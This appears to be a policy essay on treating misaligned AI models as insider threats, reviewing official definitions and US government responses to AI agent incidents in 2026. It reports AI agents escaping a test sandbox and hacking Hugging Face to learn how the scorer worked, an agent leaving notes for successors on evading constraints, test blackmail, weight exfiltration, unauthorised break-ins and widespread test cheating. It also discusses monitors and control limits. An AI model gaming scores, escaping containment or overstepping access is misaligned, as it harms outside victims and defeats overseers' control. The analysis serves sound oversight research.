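Pistillo and colleagues start from the official definition of an insider threat, which they break into two elements. An insider has authorised access to something valuable, such as information, a network or a building, and does something that can damage national security. The definition doesn't require malice, so an insider threat can be a careless employee or one who believes a leak is justified.

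They next argue that AI models now have this kind of access. The Pentagon runs commercial models on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which it uses for classified systems. Its internal AI service, GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.3 million users, and staff have used it to build agents that may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems. These examples are better evidence of the models' access than of how independently they can act. The memorandum places the staff-built agents at Impact Level 5, which is for unclassified data, and does not explain how much freedom the models on classified networks have.

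For the second element, harmful action, the memorandum matches behaviour seen in experiments to official types of insider harm. A model that secretly reports its employer to outsiders could commit an unauthorised disclosure, one that tampers with its task could commit sabotage, and one that copies out its own weights could commit theft of a contractor's property. Blackmail, which the memorandum counts as a possible leak, fits less well because someone who threatens to reveal a secret has not yet revealed it.

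Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in an artificial test may not occur in real use. In the three cases they cite from outside the laboratory, AI agents deleted a software company's database, the contents of a user's hard drive, and the emails of a Meta employee who worked on alignment. These cases resemble an employee's damaging mistake more than a betrayal.

Finally, the memorandum argues that existing programmes have a gap because most of their rules were written for people. It recommends that agencies adapt what they already do with cleared staff by testing a model in the setting where they plan to use it, continuing to check it afterwards, and deciding in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke its access. Apollo's work is testing models, so it could benefit from the first recommendation, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

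The memorandum overstates the record of the existing programmes when it describes the government's handling of human insiders as successful. One of its examples of an insider is Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who took documents to Hong Kong in May 2013, six months after the president issued the national policy on insider threats. His case is hardly evidence that the policy worked, though the policy was too new to be entirely responsible for the breach.

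### What the official texts say

The memorandum's claims about definitions are easy to check. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider threat programmes, and the national policy followed in November 2012. Both texts appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. Congress wrote a separate definition for the Pentagon in section 951 of a 2016 law, reproduced in the notes to the United States Code's *Security clearance investigations* (2017). The Pentagon's current rules are in *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), and those for contractors with classified work are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*. Two civilian agencies also publish definitions, CISA in *Defining Insider Threats* and NIST in its glossary entry *insider*.

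| Text | Main users | Who can be an insider |
|---|---|---|
| National policy, 2012 | Federal agencies with classified information | "Any person" with authorised access |
| Section 951, 2016 | The Pentagon | "A person" who has or once had access |
| Pentagon instruction, 2024 | The Pentagon | "Any person" who has or once had access |
| Contractor rules | Companies with classified work | "Cleared contractor personnel" |
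| CISA guidance | Any organisation that wants advice | "Any person" with access or inside knowledge |
| NIST glossary | Writers of technical standards | "An entity" in one definition, "any person" in two others |

The memorandum is right that an insider threat need not involve malice. The national policy, section 951, the Pentagon's instruction and the contractor rules all cover harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", as do the three definitions in NIST's *insider threat*. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has likewise counted both intentional and unintentional acts as insider events since May 2023, though it too defines an insider as "any person".

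J. David Singer's formula for threats from other states requires an estimate of intent, which is hard to make for a model. The insider threat definitions leave out malice and rely on access and harm, so an official could apply them without first deciding whether a model intends anything.

A misaligned model still fits awkwardly into CISA's categories of insider. Negligent insiders know the rules and ignore them, while accidental ones make a mistake, such as sending a document to the wrong address. Malicious insiders act for personal benefit or out of grievance. A model that works steadily towards the wrong goal has not made a slip of this kind, and it has no career to advance or grievance to act on.

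The memorandum understates the problem posed by the word "person". It lists section 951, the Pentagon's instruction and the contractor rules as texts limited to people, but it takes its basic definition of an insider threat from the national policy, which also defines an insider as "any person". In American federal law, "person" normally includes companies as well as human beings, but not software.

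The memorandum also attributes the gap to the age of the rules, which were written when only people could be insiders. That explanation is weaker for the Pentagon. The memorandum cites the Pentagon's 2014 rules, but the department replaced them in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and kept the word "person".

The NIST glossary's definition is the only one in the table that would suit a model. It describes an entity that has permission to use a system's resources but "uses them in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization". The wording comes from a glossary published by internet engineers in 2007 that counts an automated process as an entity. The definition describes misalignment inside an organisation almost exactly, but it appears in technical guidance and gives no counterintelligence office a duty to act.

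Officials could change most of the other definitions fairly easily. The president can revise the national policy, and the Pentagon can revise its own instruction. The definition in section 951 applies only within that section, so the department could probably still set up a parallel programme for models. The Pentagon's test for "authorized access" might work as it stands, because it depends on holding a credential for entering a building or a network, and a software agent can hold a digital credential.

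However, many of the tools that insider threat programmes use would be useless for a model. The Department of Defense directs its insider threat offices to draw on polygraph results and personnel records, which include payroll files, disciplinary files and requests to do outside work. None of these exists for a model. The word "person" in the definitions therefore reflects the design of the programmes, which officials built around the records that people leave.

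### Graves's three questions

Graves focuses more on what AI systems will do inside intelligence agencies than on definitions. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that within a couple of years the agency's analysts would have AI "co-workers" to help draft key judgements and check them against professional standards. A model doing this work would influence what the president reads.

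She separates three kinds of question about such a model. A wrong answer is an accuracy problem, and a software flaw that lets in a hacker is a cybersecurity problem. The counterintelligence question is whether the agency can still trust a system that has sensitive access, some discretion and influence over what officials believe, when its workings are hard to see. That question would remain open even if the model passed every accuracy test and had no known software flaws.

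The FBI and the CIA trusted Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames for too long. Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence while he spied for Moscow, and the bureau identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Ames passed CIA polygraph tests while spending far more than his salary. Both men knew how their agencies checked on staff and could adjust their behavior to those checks.

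Kim Philby's case illustrates one fear about misaligned AI. He ran the anti-Soviet section of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, while working for the Soviet Union, and later became MI6's liaison with American intelligence in Washington. Besides passing on secrets, he was in a position to influence what two governments believed about the Soviet Union. Similarly, a model that selects and summarises reports could distort an analyst's judgement without revealing any secrets.

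Graves also discusses the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them because it assumed Egypt would not attack before achieving air superiority. This case may fit AI better than Philby does, since the failure came from a sincere but mistaken assumption. It also weakens her argument for counterintelligence, because correcting that assumption didn't require a spy hunter, only analysts who were free to challenge it.

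Her strongest point is about who is responsible after something has gone wrong. If an agency learns that a model has been slanting its reports for six months, the developer can repair the model, but only the government can find out which judgements relied on those reports, reopen those judgements and warn the allies who received the reports. Counterintelligence officers already do this kind of damage assessment when they catch a spy, and it is just as necessary when a badly trained model caused the damage.

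Legal definitions make it hard to call the whole problem counterintelligence. The national policy, quoting an executive order, defines counterintelligence as work against spying, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons, or against international terrorists. The contractor rules use nearly the same definition. Under the Pentagon's instruction, an insider threat office passes a case to counterintelligence when it finds a link to foreign entities. The case of a model that went wrong in training, with no foreign involvement, would stay with the insider threat office, if that office could take it at all.

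### Motive, copies and inspection

Human spies usually have motives that investigators can look for. Graves lists money, ideology, coercion and ego, and says that none of them applies to a model. Nobody recruits a misaligned model either, unless an adversary has tampered with it. This is compatible with both publications, because official definitions of insider threat do not depend on motive, and insider threat programmes already have to deal with careless employees. In practice, though, debts, foreign contacts and sudden wealth help investigators decide whom to examine first, and a model has none of these.

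A less obvious difference is that copies of a model share the same flaws. Suppose an agency has 1,000 analysts, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a traitor. The agency should expect one traitor. If it replaces them with 1,000 copies of a single model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden flaw, the expected number of untrustworthy workers is still one, but either every copy has the flaw or none does.

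The rule that two people must approve a dangerous action is one of the oldest protections against insiders. If each analyst independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a traitor, the chance that both are is one in a million. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a flaw, the chance that two copies both have it is still one in a thousand, so the second copy adds no protection. Sandia's engineers faced the same problem with a fire that could defeat two safety devices at once. Copies of a model can behave differently because they receive different instructions and documents, but officials could not treat their failures as independent.

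Copies also make it harder to say who the insider is. The FBI ended Ames's spying by arresting him in 1994, but if an agency withdraws one software agent's credential, the same weights may still be running in hundreds of other offices. The agency would have to decide whether it is approving the weights, each agent built on them or a particular use, and whether an updated model keeps its predecessor's approval. Graves partly answers this by proposing repeated reviews that would account for changes in a model's training and in the work it does.

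An agency can inspect a model more thoroughly than it can a person. Engineers can copy a model and put it in the same situation a thousand times, which investigators could not do with Hanssen. They can also pause it and study its training data. Graves concludes that a government that could inspect a model but chose not to would find that choice hard to defend. But a government that buys a commercial model may not have its weights or training data, so it would depend on the developer for much of this work.

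Employee protections do not carry over neatly to models either. The 2011 order bars insider threat programmes from trying to deter lawful whistleblowing. But the memorandum lists whistleblowing by a model as a possible insider harm, and no whistleblower law protects a model. An agency could therefore treat a model's report of fraud as a security incident while treating the same report from an employee as protected. There may be good reasons for the difference, since a model can misread what it sees and nobody can hold it to account for a false accusation. The insider threat definitions do not supply those reasons, because they were written only with people in mind.

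### The developer's own model

Both proposals apply to models that the government uses. The memorandum is about agencies and their contractors, and Graves would place her AI counterintelligence officer "inside the agency, not the vendor". Neither would cover the unreleased model in the earlier example, which copied its own weights from its developer's servers. That model had no access to a government network, and the developer might be running it for research unrelated to any government contract.

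The contractor rules would not fill this gap even if "personnel" included software. They cover people with clearances and exist to protect classified information, and a frontier developer's weights are usually not classified. A company could follow CISA's broader advice and treat its own model as an insider, but nobody would require it to, and no government office would be responsible if the approach failed.

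Pistillo and colleagues could reply that they chose the part of the problem where the government already has authority. An agency can set conditions for its own networks without a new law, and developers that want its business may apply the same standards elsewhere. Apollo also covered developers separately, in a June 2026 study of how using AI in AI research could lead to loss of control. This is a reasonable first step, but a company tests and uses its most capable models internally before any customer receives them, so the insider approach would begin after some of the risk had arisen.

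### Looking for a traitor

A fact sheet from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps agencies run insider threat programmes, describes an insider threat as someone who "misuses or betrays" authorised access. The national standards require training for cleared employees to cover how adversaries recruit insiders. Staff with that training might begin investigating a misaligned model by asking who had recruited it.

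Sometimes that would be the right question, because a foreign service could plant a backdoor in a model. In other cases the cause would be ordinary training, as it was with the robot arm that learned to block the camera. Graves reports that Anthropic itself attributes the blackmail to what Claude learned from stories in its training data about machines that resist being shut down. If that is correct, an investigation of Claude's loyalties would have found nothing, and the remedy is different training.

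Counterintelligence services have made this mistake with people. James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA and had been a friend of Philby's, spent much of the 1960s searching for a Soviet agent inside the agency. He never found one, but his search damaged the careers of several innocent officers, and Congress later allowed the CIA to compensate some of them. With a misaligned model, the danger is instead that officials would spend months looking for foreign involvement while other copies with the same fault remained in use.

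Graves anticipates some of this, since she expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations and wants her officer to know enough about the technology to understand model auditors' work. Pistillo and colleagues could add that an agency has to contain the harm before it knows the cause, just as it would suspend an employee's access after a leak before working out whether the leak was deliberate. That is a good answer for the first days of an incident, but afterwards, who can fix the problem depends on the cause. Counterintelligence officers can pursue a foreign service that tampered with a model, but only the developer can correct a fault in its training, and an insider threat office has no authority to make the developer do so.

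## How governments classified the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 American officials faced a case that no insider threat office could have handled. A frontier developer's own agents broke into another company, and no foreign service, criminal or employee had told them to. Within four months the federal government had an accord with the developers, a task force under the director of national intelligence, and another in the Justice Department. Officials agreed on the founding texts of all three after outsiders had been harmed, so the wording is good evidence of the categories they used.

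### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public repository where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July an intruder got into its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company revoked the credentials, reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

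OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it believed had no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August, the same day as reports by OpenAI and Redwood Research. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

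In July, CNAS thought the agents were after the answers to the test. METR later concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. Either way, this is large-scale specification gaming, because the agents pursued the score instead of the skill it was meant to measure.

The attack was also a loss of control under definitions that include temporary loss, but not under the 2026 International AI Safety Report's standard, because OpenAI contained the agents once it knew about them. For a week after the attack ended, the people nominally in charge of the agents did not know what the agents had done.

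### Anthropic's tests and the visa forms

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one model had run on 15 outside systems.

These break-ins may have a different cause from the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents had abandoned the task they were given. If engineers tell a model to attack a practice target and mistakenly leave a real network within its reach, the model may be doing much of what they asked, and the fault is in how they set up the test.

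In a third case, Anthropic agents undergoing tests submitted 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas through the State Department's website between May and August, according to a *New York Times* report cited by MeriTalk (2026). The damage was slight, and it isn't clear that the agents broke into anything, because the public can fill in visa forms.

All these incidents became known partly because they affected outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms a third party than one that stays inside their own systems. CNAS cites a Reuters report of an internal incident in which an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's infrastructure, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape internal constraints. This comes close to a textbook case of misalignment, but there was no outside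 victim to report it to the police.

### The export restriction in June

In June, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had not yet publicly disclosed its test break-ins, so the break-ins probably do not explain the decision.

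Accounts of the official reason differ, and the choice of export controls is better evidence of what officials feared. Export controls determine which foreigners may receive a technology, so they suit the fear that a rival will acquire or misuse a model much better than the fear that the model will misbehave on its developer's own servers. The remedy, stronger security, also suggests that officials feared rivals. But officials worried about a model for any reason might use export controls simply because the law already exists and works quickly.

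The restriction also shows that Washington has some power over developers, since officials kept two commercial models from customers without a new law. Sharing controlled technology with some foreign employees counts as an export, so such a restriction could also interrupt work inside the company. But it is an indirect way to deal with misalignment, because a developer could comply fully by keeping foreigners away from the model without changing the model's behaviour.

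President Trump's executive order of the same month also treated the danger as coming from outside the developers. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2026), gave the committee responsible for the government's most sensitive computer systems 30 days to make their cyber defence a priority. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House reviewed its model-testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It kept the framework private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the events of July changed what the government tests for. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

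### The White House Accord

On 29 September the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They committed their companies to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls on models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
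4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* connects the agreement with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and the agreement's wording supports this. Under the first layer, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models. They also promise that the models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The text Trump signed therefore covers both the monitoring of alignment and hacking that nobody told a model to do.

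The commitment calls for monitoring around "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", so it covers alignment mainly where it affects dangers that officials already recognise. A model that sabotaged its developer's research would be a serious case of misalignment, but it would fit this clause only because the word "like" leaves the list open.

The auditors' task is also narrower than early press reports suggested. Under the Accord, they are to judge whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Hindustan Times wrote that they would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which would directly test for misalignment, but in the Accord the companies state that aim for themselves. If a developer builds a monitor to catch nine out of ten attempts by agents to leave a test environment, and it does, an auditor could report that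 the monitor works as intended even if the agents try to leave every day.

The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, so two auditors might reach different verdicts on similar models. The Accord is also voluntary, though it says that turning the steps into law later "may make sense".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The group held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the charter began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That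 period ends on 12 February 2027.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* sets out most of the division of work:

| Official | Regular post | Task in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the Force and, with Cairncross, works on carrying out the Accord |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Works with Clayton on the Accord |
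| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Leader of the president's council of science advisers | A study of AI risks |

Michael's committee will largely decide how the government classifies the next incident. Its job is to create ways for developers to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a user's trick for getting a model past its safeguards. Companies' security staff already look for the three named items. The attack on Hugging Face would certainly count as a hack, but the notes that an agent left for its successors would have to go under "other issues".

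Officials have not decided whether reporting will be compulsory. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the charter proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to report incidents, and MeriTalk reports that Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force is considering this. The White House account of the first meeting, carried by NDTV, says the members discussed no new laws or rules. These reports are compatible if the members are leaving the question for their final recommendations. On 25 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would make disclosure mandatory.

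The study has three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order, but its list of dangers is much the same, with a vaguer heading for the evasion of human control. "Control" could mean keeping a capable agent within limits, which would require the science advisers to address misalignment, but the word "accountability" could also make the chapter about legal liability.

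### The developer as the responsible party

Clayton and Kupor have mostly talked about responsibility. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI products that hack websites. In the week of the first meeting, the Force's four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, poor corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility". In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor pointed to existing law on product liability and corporate responsibility, and said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims. Clayton expects the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to handle enforcement.

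Holding the company that built and ran an agent responsible for the damage it causes gives officials a named actor, which misalignment otherwise lacks. They do not have to decide whether the agent intended anything or find out why its training went wrong. A developer that expects to pay for its agents' damage also has a reason to prevent it, and its engineers know far more than any official about how to do so.

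The law may not support this as well as Clayton's sentence suggests. Legal experts warn, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, that legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The cases of 2026 illustrate several difficulties:

- American product liability mainly covers companies that sell or distribute a defective product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and one of the models was not on sale.
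- Hugging Face could sue for negligence instead. It would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses on that ground.
- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law against hacking, generally requires someone to act knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI did not intend the attack, and the agents are not legal persons.
- The visa applications caused hardly any damage to claim for.

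Liability is weakest when an incident does little harm but is a serious warning sign. The agent's notes to its successors might matter more for the future than 20 unfinished visa forms, but nobody outside OpenAI could have sued over the notes or the training that led to them.

Clayton has suggested another approach, in which the rules grow out of dialogue. He has cited the risk management used by the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired. Bank supervision is a promising precedent because in 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on the harm a bank can suffer from errors in its own financial models, a risk that involves no adversary. The guidance asks banks to test their models independently and monitor them in use, and supervisors can check whether they do. But supervisors already had authority over banks when they wrote the guidance, and no federal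 agency yet has the same authority over AI developers.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department took a more traditional view of the danger. Its leaders signed a memorandum on 13 October creating the department's own task force, and announced it on 5 November. The purpose stated in the memorandum, as quoted by National Law Review (2026), is to protect American leadership from misuse of the technology by foreign states and those they sponsor, transnational criminal organisations, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of technologies "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

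The task force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, is to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, keep investigations from interfering with each other, recommend priorities, and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It also takes over the work of an earlier AI task force and writes guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures. When it asks, prosecutors are to notify it before they open AI investigations or bring charges.

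Every actor in the memorandum is a person or an organisation doing something wrong. A developer whose agents attacked an outsider could come under "other unlawful conduct" if prosecutors found a law that the developer had broken. Guidance on compliance might also influence how a developer sets up its tests. However, "misuse" is a poor description of what happened at OpenAI, where engineers ran a legitimate test and the agents did something else. The department's lawyers would have to enforce Clayton's rule about responsible developers, but the department has defined its task almost entirely in terms of human wrongdoers.

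A case from the same month shows how much easier it is for officials to use the familiar category of espionage. The FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. FBI director Kash Patel called protecting the secrets behind AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The man's lawyer replied that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Clayton cited the case when he called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", but he did not say that a state was behind it.

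The FBI's director immediately classified the listening device case as counterintelligence, although investigators had one suspect, one device and no public proof of a foreign sponsor. Officials had an established procedure for that kind of case but not for the attack by 700 AI agents, which gave them no suspect to arrest. This doesn't mean that they took the attack less seriously, since OpenAI had already disclosed that its models were behind it, and Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials and patched its systems.

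### Which category each measure uses

Each federal measure relies mainly on one of four categories: foreign adversary, cyber breach, product liability, or misalignment, though some draw on more than one.

| Measure | Main category | Where misalignment could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Export restriction on two Anthropic models, June | Foreign adversary, judging by the instrument | Nowhere obvious |
| White House Accord, September | Misalignment and cyber breach | Companies monitor "alignment" and prevent unintended hacking |
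| The Force's reporting protocols, October | Cyber breach | "Other issues" |
| The Force's warnings to developers, October | Product liability | The developer answers for harm whatever its cause |
| The Force's risk study, October | Cyber and biological threats, with a separate heading for control | "Model control and accountability" |
| Justice Department task force, October | Foreign adversary and ordinary crime | "Other unlawful conduct" by a company |

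The text that refers to misalignment most explicitly has the least legal force, while the two measures that rest on established powers, export control and prosecution, allow for it least. This pattern is weaker evidence because the measures did not all respond to the same event. The export restriction came before the incidents were public.

Other governments' rules would have classified the attack on Hugging Face differently. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the attack would not have been a reportable loss of control, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI might have had to report it under the state law's clause on models that deceive their developers, but lawyers could dispute each part of that test. Under the European Union's code of practice, the attack would probably have been a reportable cybersecurity breach, a category that is simpler to apply because it depends on what happened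 to the computers.

Meanwhile, Britain's AI Security Institute was measuring the behaviour itself. CNAS reports that in July the institute published evaluations in which every frontier model cheated or tried to. Testers can collect such evidence before anyone outside the developer suffers a loss, and it would have been relevant to OpenAI's agents whether or not they had found a way onto the internet.

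### Alignment failure or poor containment

Specialists also disagreed about the incidents. Many alignment researchers saw agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them, and expect such behavior to become more dangerous as agents grow more capable and learn to conceal their reasoning. Many security practitioners saw companies that had failed to take basic precautions with software they knew was capable of hacking.

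Good evidence supports both readings. METR had recently found that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating, so the behaviour of OpenAI's agents was not an isolated case. On the other side, those agents passed tens of thousands of messages among themselves, and OpenAI learned of the attack after its victim had announced it. Anthropic described its own tests as misconfigured. Better monitoring might have caught much of this without any advance in alignment.

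The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a middle position in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model so that it is less likely to do harm, from control, which surrounds the model with limits and monitoring. Like the security practitioners, they treat the incidents as mainly a security problem, and they argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they think old security methods are not enough, because future agents will be harder to contain. They want more research on control, tools that are practical for companies, and changes inside companies that make someone responsible for using those tools.

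Some invented figures help to show what is at stake between the two sides. Let *a* be the share of agents that try to leave their environment, *c* the share of those attempts that succeed, and *n* the number of agents. If the agents act independently,

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − *a* × *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5 percent of agents try to leave and 2 percent of attempts succeed, each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70 percent. Halving either share, through better alignment or better containment, lowers that chance only to about 45 percent. To bring it below 1 percent with containment alone, engineers would have to stop all but about one attempt in 6,000. Real agents don't act independently, especially when they exchange messages, so this calculation can't estimate the risk at OpenAI. It does suggest that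 a developer running many agents will need more than modest progress on alignment or containment alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still spend the next dollar on control, which they think companies have neglected while alignment received most of the funding. That is plausible for the agents of 2026. Their wider optimism depends on control keeping pace with agents' abilities, and their evidence for that is weaker. They are reassured that rogue behaviour became visible while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. But incidents are more likely to become public when agents cover their tracks badly, so the public record overrepresents such agents. Greenblatt's point about undisclosed cases weakens their evidence further. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident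 that companies would take basic precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the assumption that an agent outside human control is catastrophic in itself, and prefer to build defences against specific dangers, beginning with cyberattacks. Governments find that advice easy to follow because they already have agencies for specific dangers. An alignment researcher would answer that a list of known dangers leaves out whatever a misaligned model does next. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can act before resolving this disagreement and, like Clayton, favour making developers liable for their agents.

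### Fit and ownership after the incidents

The incidents weaken Premise 1, that security institutions act on threats that fit their categories, but do not refute it. Institutions do not act *only* on such threats, since the director of national intelligence is overseeing a study of model control prompted in part by agents that were not working for a foreign power. Officials also moved quickly. The Force came eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the Atomic Weapon Safety Board came seven years after the first recorded American nuclear weapon accident.

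Officials acted mainly on the part of the problem that already looked familiar, which was the agents' effects on other people's computers. They described the agents' behaviour as a hack to be reported or a product that somebody must answer for. Familiarity is not the only possible explanation for their response. The incidents had a victim and received a great deal of publicity shortly before an election, which might have led officials to act whatever category the danger belonged to. A firm federal response to an incident that stayed inside a developer's systems would be better evidence against the idea that security institutions recognise espionage more readily than misalignment than anything that happened in 2026.

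If the Force's report recommends a permanent office to examine how models behave before anyone is hurt, security institutions will have extended their categories, as they did for accidental nuclear detonation. If it recommends only faster breach reporting and tighter protection against spies, the strict form of premise 1 will look more credible than it does now.

Premise 3 is that misalignment fits no existing category and that no institution is responsible for it. The incidents weaken the first claim, because a misaligned agent that breaks into a computer clearly fits the category of cyber breach, although that category doesn't cover misaligned agents that don't break into anything. The Force has a mandate and senior officials, but its founders gave it 120 days and it makes recommendations to the president, so it isn't yet an institution responsible for misalignment.

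In his account of the visa applications, Clayton said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and keep the same thing from happening again. Any competent security team can help with a patch and confirm that it works. Preventing a recurrence may require Anthropic to retrain its model or confine it better, and no published text makes a federal office responsible for checking that it has done so.

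## Whether security agendas crowd out misalignment

Officials gave both espionage and misalignment more attention in the autumn of 2026. The Super Intelligence Force began a study that includes model control, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device. According to premise 4, security agendas crowd out work on misalignment. Rising attention to both doesn't refute this, because misalignment might have received even more attention if officials had worried less about spies.

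### Three claims about attention

The complaint that governments neglect misalignment can mean three things:

1. Misalignment gets less attention than theft.
2. Misalignment gets less attention than it deserves.
3. Misalignment gets less attention because theft gets more.

A researcher can show that misalignment gets less attention than theft by counting staff, dollars, hearings or pages. Showing that it gets less than it deserves also requires a standard, such as how much harm another million dollars would prevent if officials spent it on one threat or the other. Nobody can estimate that well for misalignment, and people who agreed on the estimate might still disagree about how much to spend on unlikely disasters.

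Crowding out is a claim about cause. Economists use the term for government borrowing that raises interest rates and so discourages private investment. They compare what firms invested with what they would have invested if the government had borrowed less. The same comparison works for agencies. If *M*<sub>1</sub> is the amount of work an agency does on misalignment, and *M*<sub>0</sub> is the amount it would have done without its extra work on theft,

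crowding out = *M*<sub>0</sub> − *M*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose an agency has 20 analysts, with ten working on theft and two on misalignment, and Congress pays for five more to work on theft. Misalignment's share of the staff falls from 10 to 8 percent. But if the agency would also have had two people on misalignment without the new funding, no misalignment work has been crowded out. Now suppose the agency also hires one person for misalignment, but would have hired four if its recruiters had not been busy looking for counterintelligence specialists. Three misalignment hires have been crowded out, even though the misalignment team has grown.

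Nobody can observe *M*<sub>0</sub>, so a researcher has to estimate it from similar agencies or from the same agency at another time. A count taken on one date can't provide that estimate.

### Eight agenda documents

A rough way to compare security agendas is to check whether each one mentions theft, mentions misalignment or loss of control, assigns an office to deal with misalignment, and sets a deadline or provides money for that work.

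Three prominent texts come from outside government. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI as capable as people could arrive by about 2027. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes an intelligence and defence agenda for the United States and its allies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adapts ideas from nuclear strategy to AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

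Five more are official. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for extreme AI risks in April 2024. President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, and President Trump released his AI Action Plan in July 2025. The other two are 2026 bills that have not become law. One is the House's defence authorisation bill for the 2027 fiscal year, described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Its entry covers only the programme it would create for reporting AI incidents. The other is a Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

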